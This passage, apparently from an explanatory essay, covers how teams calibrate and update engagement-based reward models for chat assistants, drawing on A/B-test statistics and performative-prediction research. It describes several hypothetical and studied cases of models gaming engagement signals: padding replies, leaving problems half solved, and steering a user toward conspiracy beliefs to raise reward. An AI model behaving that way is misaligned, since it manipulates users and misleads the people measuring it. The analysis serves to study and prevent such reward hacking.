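An earlier batch of 90 comparisons, also run after the freeze, shows this more directly. The raw score got the direction wrong in all 22 of the batch's comparisons between tiers. The full formula got all 22 right, and so did the formula without the classifier. Removing the tier term brought back all 22 errors. Knowing which model was in the higher tier was enough to predict the direction, so these cases are no evidence that the classifier can recognise an engaging reply.

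Between tiers, the raw score had worked better in older experiments, where it was right 57 times and pointed in the wrong direction 6 times. But in the eight comparisons where it favoured the candidate most strongly, it was never right and pointed in the wrong direction six times. All 22 new comparisons fell in that range. Their unusually high scores should have been a warning, as with version 12 of Meta's AI characters.

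Among candidates of the same tier, calibration added only two correct calls. The gain of 3.7 points has a range from 0 to 11.1, so the experiments don't establish that calibration helps there. Same-tier comparisons matter more in practice, because the team uses the score to choose between training checkpoints and between system prompts, and those choices mostly involve a single tier. The score still has some value for them, since coin flips would reach an F1 of about 30% on these 78 comparisons and neither score made a call in the wrong direction. But in the earlier batch, only one of 68 same-tier comparisons had a significant live effect, and the calibrated score missed it while making 12 calls on comparisons without one.

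The calibrated score did better than the five other evaluators that Meta's teams were using, which were a mix of language-model judges and rule-based checks. On 157 comparisons that all the methods had scored, the calibrated score reached 72.4% and the best of the five reached 46.7%. The raw score reached 55.0%, which was not clearly better than 46.7%.

### Which conversations to test

Many turns in a conversation don't help distinguish a good assistant from a poor one, since almost any model can answer a greeting. Li and colleagues had a language model read whole logged conversations and find the *critical turns*, where the next reply could change the user's progress and where a weaker and a stronger assistant would probably differ. Examples include resolving an ambiguous request or recovering after a misunderstanding. They ranked conversations by the number of critical turns and how decisive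 those turns were.

The ranking helped most with small test sets. With 100 conversations, F1 was 66.3% for the top-ranked ones and 32.4% for random ones. With 500, it was 74.7% and 59.5%. With 1,000, the advantage shrank to about three points. The ranked set also scored lower with 1,000 conversations than with 500, which suggests that differences of a few points in these tests are mostly noise. Because the judge read what happened after each turn, it may have favoured moments whose importance is clear only in hindsight.

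The team also had a simulated user continue each conversation, so the candidate had to deal with the consequences of its own reply. With 1,000 critical cases, F1 rose from 68.2% with no further turns to 79.4% after one and 81.9% after three, but fell to 76.2% after eight. Simulated conversations probably drift further from real ones as they get longer.

For a fixed number of classifier runs, scoring extra turns also worked better than scoring more cases. Scoring 250 conversations through three extra turns takes 1,000 runs and gave an F1 of 79.8%. Using 1,000 runs to score single replies gave 68.2%, and scoring all 5,000 available cases once gave 77.6%.

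These figures come from 130 comparisons in six experiments, and the team chose the best settings on the same data. On a broader set of 218 comparisons from 11 experiments, three extra turns added 6.6 points, with a range of −6.7 to 23.7. The extra turns also did not correct the reversed comparisons between tiers. Simulated turns are promising, but a team should test them on new experiments before using them routinely.

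### Shared noise in past experiments

Li and colleagues tested the whole chain at once, so their results don't show separately that six-hour returns are a good label. A team can check a label directly by looking at whether the versions that raised it in past A/B tests also raised the outcome. This comparison doesn't establish the surrogate condition for a new kind of change, and it can also be statistically misleading.

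Suppose a company runs 100 tests in which both groups get the same version of a product. In some tests, the second group will by chance contain more enthusiasts, who write more messages and use the product on more days, so both measures will seem to have risen. In other tests, it will contain fewer enthusiasts, and both measures will seem to have fallen. Across the 100 tests, the two measures will rise and fall together even though nothing had any effect.

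Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, work out the size of this error. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities move together, in their original units. If each experiment divides n users equally between two groups, then on average

observed covariance = true covariance + (4/n) · Ω,

where Ω is the covariance of the two measures among individual users. A company can estimate Ω very precisely from its whole user base, so the correction is to subtract (4/n) · Ω.

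In an invented example, each test has 20,000 users. The standard deviation is 10 for weekly messages and 2 for weekly active days. The two metrics have a correlation of 0.25 among users, so their covariance Ω is 0.25 × 10 × 2 = 5.

| | Covariance of effects across tests |
|---|---|
| Observed | +0.0008 |
| Shared noise, 4/20,000 × 5 | +0.0010 |
| Corrected | −0.0002 |

Before correction, versions that bring more messages also appear to bring more active days. After correction, the relationship appears slightly negative, as we would expect if some versions had raised message counts by giving incomplete answers. Running more tests of the same size doesn't remove the error, because each has the same bias, but larger tests shrink it. With 200,000 users, the noise term would be 0.0001 and the observed covariance would also be negative.

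Bibaut and colleagues found the distortion in 96 comparisons at Netflix. The slope relating a short-term metric to a long-term one was about 50% steeper with one million users per experiment than with 15 million. The correction reduced the typical error by about 63%. They measured error against the corrected estimate from the full experiments, so this shows that the method gives consistent answers with less data but doesn't show that those answers are true.

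Splitting the users is another way to avoid shared noise. In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) use some of the users in each past test to decide which version a rule would have launched, and the others to measure how much that version would have gained. If one group happens to include more enthusiastic users, that can't affect both the decision and the measured gain. Applied to 123 past tests, the method suggested that a new rule would increase the total gain in Netflix's main metric by 33%, and Netflix adopted the rule.

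This problem affects comparisons of two live measurements, such as hearts and retention in the same A/B tests. It doesn't affect Meta's offline scores, which are computed on fixed prompts before any user sees the candidate, so their errors don't depend on which users later join the test.

### When the correction makes a ranking worse

Removing noise gives a better estimate of how strongly each signal is related to the outcome, but it doesn't always lead to a better choice of signal. *The Noise Is the Signal* (Provenzano, 2026) shows why with two candidate signals.

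| | Signal A | Signal B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True covariance with the outcome | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Shared noise | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

A is the better signal, and it leads both before and after the correction. But the observed figures are uncertain because there are few past experiments, and subtracting the shared noise narrows the gap from 0.8 to 0.2 without reducing that uncertainty. To rank A first as reliably as before, the team would need 16 times as many experiments.

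Provenzano studied 262 experiments and 69 candidate metrics at the online retailer Zalando, with short-term profit as the outcome. Metrics with more shared noise tended to be better proxies there, with a rank correlation of 0.65. In simulations based on these experiments, uncorrected correlations put 82% of pairs of metrics in the right order, compared with 64% for a full correction and 85% for a milder method that adjusts for noise in the signal but not for shared noise. Tests on held-out real experiments ranked the methods in much the same order, though none of the individual differences was statistically significant.

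The result depends on good signals also having the most shared noise. If the pattern were reversed, with A's noise at 0.2 and B's at 1.0, B would lead the uncorrected ranking by 1.8 to 1.2, and more experiments would only make the team more confident in the wrong signal. Engagement signals could easily behave like this, because enthusiasts write more follow-up messages and return more often, but a model that provokes follow-ups may drive people away.

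A team can check which case applies by measuring the signal on a random half of the users and the outcome on the other half, then comparing the resulting ranking with the amount of shared noise. It should also evaluate its final choice on separate users. At Zalando, the uncorrected ranking's correlation with later gains appeared to be 0.56 when the decision and the gain came from the same customers, but only 0.25 when they came from different customers.

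The best signal also depends on the size of the next experiment. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, who worked with 307 tests of a recommender system, define a signal's quality as

ρ / √(1 + noise/variation),

where ρ is the correlation between its true effects and those on the outcome, "noise" is the variance of its measurement error in the new test, and "variation" is the variance of its true effects across tests. Suppose survey answers have ρ = 0.9 but eight times as much noise as variation, while follow-up messages have ρ = 0.6 and equal amounts. The qualities are 0.30 and 0.42, so the messages are the better guide. With ten times as many users they become 0.67 and 0.57, and the survey wins. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) extends this reasoning to tests that also measure the main outcome. The larger the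 test, the more weight the outcome itself should get, and in an infinitely large test it should get all of it.

### Predicting engagement better

None of the checks so far tests the outcome measure itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge that theirs doesn't measure user welfare, and that a return within six hours doesn't show whether the user came back because the assistant had been useful or because it hadn't. The short window may even favour returns driven by impulse. In the model by Agarwal and colleagues, if impulse and usefulness trigger the same number of returns overall and their effects fade at the speeds used in most of the simulations, impulse accounts for almost three quarters of the returns triggered within six hours.

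Calibration can't correct the flaws in engagement as a measure, because it adjusts the offline score to match live engagement. A perfectly calibrated score would have correctly predicted that users would like the April 2025 update of GPT-4o. If a version keeps people chatting by leaving problems half solved, a more accurate score makes the team more likely to select it.

Selecting candidates by score also hides the score's errors. Li and colleagues could compare predictions with results only for candidates that had completed a live test. A candidate that helps a small group, such as speakers of a less common language, may barely change average engagement and so never get a live test. Li and colleagues recommend that people review the lowest-ranked candidates instead of rejecting them automatically. A team could also test a few candidates chosen at random, which would show how often good candidates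 are rejected because of their scores and provide data for refitting the formula as models and users change.

The team can connect the score to the intended goal by freezing a second formula that predicts answers to a delayed survey and checking it in the same way. This will take longer because few past experiments will have collected such answers.

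## Updating the reward model as behaviour changes

Training a model on a signal can change what the signal means, because users then react to different replies.

Suppose a team treats slow reading as a sign of a good reply. This is accurate at first, because users like 70% of the replies they read slowly and 40% of those they read quickly. But when the team rewards slow reading, the new model learns to pad its replies, and users now read slowly because the answer is hard to find. They like only 45% of the replies they read slowly, compared with 55% of those they read quickly.

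| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that users read slowly | 50% | 70% |
| Slowly read replies that users like | 70% | 45% |
| Quickly read replies that users like | 40% | 55% |
| All replies that users like | 55% | 48% |
| Forecast from the old rates | 55% | 61% |

The engagement log contains only the first row. If the new model had written more absorbing replies instead of padded ones, the log could show the same rise from 50% to 70%, and users might like 61% of the replies. More logs of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases. Refitting the reward model on the new logs, with slow reading still as the label, would make things worse, because those logs contain many more padded replies that people read slowly.

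Explicit ratings can settle whether the signal has reversed. With 400 ratings of slowly read replies and 400 of quickly read ones, the team has about an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point reversal and can estimate the gap to within about 7 points. About 25 ratings in each group would usually show that the old 30-point advantage has gone, which is reason enough to stop training on the signal. But the team shouldn't just start rewarding quick reading, because the 55% figure comes from a model that hadn't been trained to write replies that are read quickly, and it too could change in the next round.

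### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give this feedback a mathematical form. A model with parameters θ produces its own data distribution, D(θ), because people react to what it does. Repeated retraining then means choosing

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. When the loss function is smooth and curved enough, retraining converges to such a model if

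ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far the data can move when the parameters move by one unit, γ is the curvature of the loss, and β is how strongly the slope of the loss responds to a change in the data. The condition means that each refit has to correct more error than the next release introduces. Large language models don't satisfy the curvature assumption, so for them the condition is only a guide.

A model can be stable under retraining and still perform badly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove this in *Outside the Echo Chamber* with an example in which the data point is always z = εθ and the loss is −βθz + γθ²/2. With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.6, each retraining multiplies θ by 0.6, so the model settles at θ = 0. But when we include the data's response to θ, the loss is −0.1θ², which is highest at θ = 0. Retraining moves towards the worst possible model because each step treats the data as fixed.

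The loss in this theory also measures prediction error, not benefit to users. In the padding example, a policy that pads and a reward model that predicts slow reading perfectly could be stable together. Retraining would then change neither, and the team might mistake that stability for success.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. He assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, while the rest follows the model's own prediction, because a platform shows videos with high predicted watch time more prominently. Retraining then gives

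next prediction = (a · quality + b · current prediction) / (1 + δ),

where δ is the strength of a penalty on large predictions. With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and no penalty, each round removes a tenth of the remaining error, so removing 90% takes 22 rounds. With δ = 1 it takes three. The predictions then come out about 11 times too small, but they rank the videos by quality, even though the platform's influence is nine times as strong.

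This result is reassuring for a recommender that meets its assumptions, one of which is that feedback is equally strong for every video. Hardt also works out the case where feedback strength varies, and there a lower-quality video can rank higher. Without a penalty, a video with a quality component of 0.3 and feedback of 0.2 gets a prediction of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, while one with 0.2 and 0.6 gets 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The stable part of a signal also may not be quality. Longer text takes longer to read whichever model is in use, so retraining on raw reading times could lead the reward model to favour length. The proof also assumes that a release may change how often each kind of item appears but doesn't add or remove kinds, and a chat model breaks this assumption whenever its style changes.

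In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) show another way the loop can fail. They gave 100 simulated users fixed tastes and compared recommenders that trained once with recommenders that retrained at every step on behaviour they had already influenced. More rounds of retraining made users' choices more alike without making those choices more useful to them. The users who became most like others tended to benefit least from the system.

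### When the users change too

Using a product can change a person's tastes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. His first exposure is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, so each later one is worth +100. His ratings are honest throughout, and he ends up satisfied. A system that maximises the total of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him whenever it has at least three recommendations to make, since −100 + 100 + 100 is positive.

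Freezing the reward model before Bob has seen anything would prevent this. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the company collects his ratings, a frozen model keeps recommending them even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and his co-authors compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each rule either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that, in many settings, it permits only doing nothing. Refitting more often therefore lowers the risk of holding users to views they have outgrown, but raises the risk of rewarding a model for changing them. I don't think a team can avoid both risks, but it can measure whether its users are changing.

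There is good evidence that using an AI can change what people want from it. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, analyse preferences in the month-long trial that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 ChatGPT users. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). The researchers had assigned conversation topics at random. Among people with personal topics, the share choosing an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while among those with non-personal topics it barely moved, so the personal conversations probably caused the shift. That may be good for someone who has nobody else to talk to. The trial didn't test training on engagement, but a company that rewarded its model for personal conversations could raise engagement by changing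 what people want from the product.

Ratings can also change while the model stays the same. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made versions of a Llama model that were more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of them every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided a relationship. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. People also became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Most of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. Helpfulness ratings hardly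 differed between the two kinds of version throughout. A team that trains its reward model on first-day ratings would overvalue warmth, even if it refits the model often.

### How fast a reward model goes out of date

The most detailed figures on ageing reward models come from work on Meta's AI characters. Nie and colleagues trained a new reward model after collecting each batch of annotated comparisons, and tested every model on every batch. The table shows accuracy on replies to recorded conversations, where guessing would score 50%. Each model was trained on all batches up to its date in 2024.

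| Latest training batch | 23 September | 18 October | 18 November | 29 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy was 72.5% on its own batch but only 56–58% on the later ones. On comparisons from live conversations between annotators and the characters, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50–51%, which is roughly chance. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy with no real loss on the old batches, so there was little reason to discard old comparisons.

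The September model's accuracy fell 15 points within a month, but was about the same in December as in October. If preferences had been drifting steadily, it should have kept falling, so it seems more likely that each batch had its own peculiarities. The models writing the replies, the users' conversations and the product's features all changed between batches. The team also revised some of its questions to annotators as new faults appeared, although it tried to keep the guidelines consistent. Because annotators made these choices, the figures don't show whether users' own signals, such as a thumbs-up, had changed their meaning.

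A reward model's accuracy can fall even if nobody's taste changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model is an approximation that best fits the kinds of reply in its training data. When the policy starts to write other kinds, a different approximation would fit better, so even unlimited data from the old policy can lead to the wrong result. A team can test this explanation by asking its current annotators to rejudge a few hundred of the old pairs. If they agree with the old verdicts, the replies have changed rather than the standard used to judge them.

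Nie and colleagues also compared recent and older user traffic as sources of prompts for reinforcement learning. They trained two models from the same checkpoint, one on conversations with the latest model version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent traffic had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. They give no margin of error, but the gain in depth is large compared with those from most of their releases. Because the test varied only the prompts, it shows the benefit of training on conversations like those the current model will have, but doesn't show whether a newer reward model would help.

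### Five hours or five weeks

Meta released its eight public versions over about nine months, roughly one every five weeks. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues can collect responses to the current checkpoint of Composer, update the weights, run regression tests and release the result in about five hours. Cursor follows a similar routine for Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Most other providers, by contrast, release a new model every few months, according to Cursor.

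Updating quickly keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Jackson and colleagues argue that this matters because the reward is noisy even with on-policy data, and training on an older model's data makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Feedback within an hour is soon enough to catch broken code.

Retention and slow harm take much longer to appear. At full speed, Cursor could release 33 more checkpoints before it knew whether someone who used the first one was active a week later. By then that person might have used several of them, and nobody could tell which one was responsible. Small losses also add up faster. If each release reduced the share of replies that users like by 0.05 percentage points, 144 releases in a month would reduce it by about 7 points. Fast updates therefore make a holdout group more important.

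The theory gives some support for waiting. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) warns that releasing updates too eagerly can shift the data so much that training no longer converges. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that delays retraining because the environment adapts to a new policy only gradually. Users also adapt gradually, so data from the first few hours comes from people who are still getting used to the change. Cursor expects to wait longer as its agents take on longer tasks, since users will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit.

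A sensible compromise is to update the policy more often than the reward. The policy can update every few hours where feedback is quick and users can check the work. The reward, meaning the signals, their weights and the rules that turn logs into labels, should change only after the team has looked at evidence that takes longer to arrive. There is much less reason to update either quickly in a companion app, whose effects on people take weeks to develop.

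### An update procedure

The team starts by setting aside a *fixed audit set* of perhaps 1,000 pairs of replies with well-checked verdicts, which it never uses for training. The set should include known tricks, such as a padded reply against a concise one or a needless goodbye against a plain ending. Every new reward model has to pass this audit. It catches a refitted model that now fails on cases earlier models got right, but it can't detect that behaviour has changed since the set was built, just as the September model's accuracy on its own batch didn't show how accurate it would be in October.

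For that, the team needs fresh explicit ratings from a random sample of users, including those who never react. If a product gives 100,000 replies a day, asks users to rate 1% of them, and gets answers to a tenth of those requests, it collects 100 ratings a day. Collecting the 800 ratings in the padding example would then take eight days, provided the team samples slowly and quickly read replies equally. This limits how often the team can check what its signal means.

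The team also sends a small share of conversations, say 1% chosen at random, to a fixed earlier version that still meets current safety standards. This keeps older kinds of reply in the data. Because the same users rate both versions, it also helps the team tell whether a change in ratings comes from the replies or from the users.

| Link between signal and ratings, new version | Same link, fixed version | What probably changed | Response |
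|---|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | Nothing important | Keep the reward model |
| Weaker or reversed | As before | The replies | Refit, or drop the signal |
| Weaker or reversed | Weaker or reversed | The users, or the survey | Find out which before refitting |

In the last case, the team can show some of the same replies to new users and to members of a holdout group. If these people dislike replies that long-standing users have come to like, refitting on the long-standing users' ratings would reward the model for having changed those users' preferences.

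Triggers for refitting can be fairly sensitive, because an unnecessary refit does little harm if the new reward model passes the audit. One possible rule is to refit when accuracy on 1,000 fresh comparisons falls 5 points below its level at the last fit. A sample of that size measures accuracy to within about 3 points. The same applies to the calibration formula that Li and colleagues froze, and they keep new experimental results for refitting it.

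A team that tests for a reversal every week at the usual 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so it should confirm an apparent reversal with a second sample and can pause training on the signal in the meantime. After a safety failure, the team should go back to the earlier version at once. If users like fewer replies than they did under the fixed version, by more than the release rule allows, it should confirm the drop before going back. It has to withdraw the faulty reward along with the policy, or the next round of training will produce the same replies.

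Finally, the team *records every change to the reward*, with the date, the reason and the results before and after. This includes less obvious changes, such as a new filter, a reworded question to annotators or a moved button. Cursor's decision to count broken tool calls as failures was a change of this kind, and scores from before and after it aren't comparable. Each entry should also name the model version that wrote the replies in the training data, so that someone who later investigates a fall in accuracy can rebuild and rerun the old comparison.
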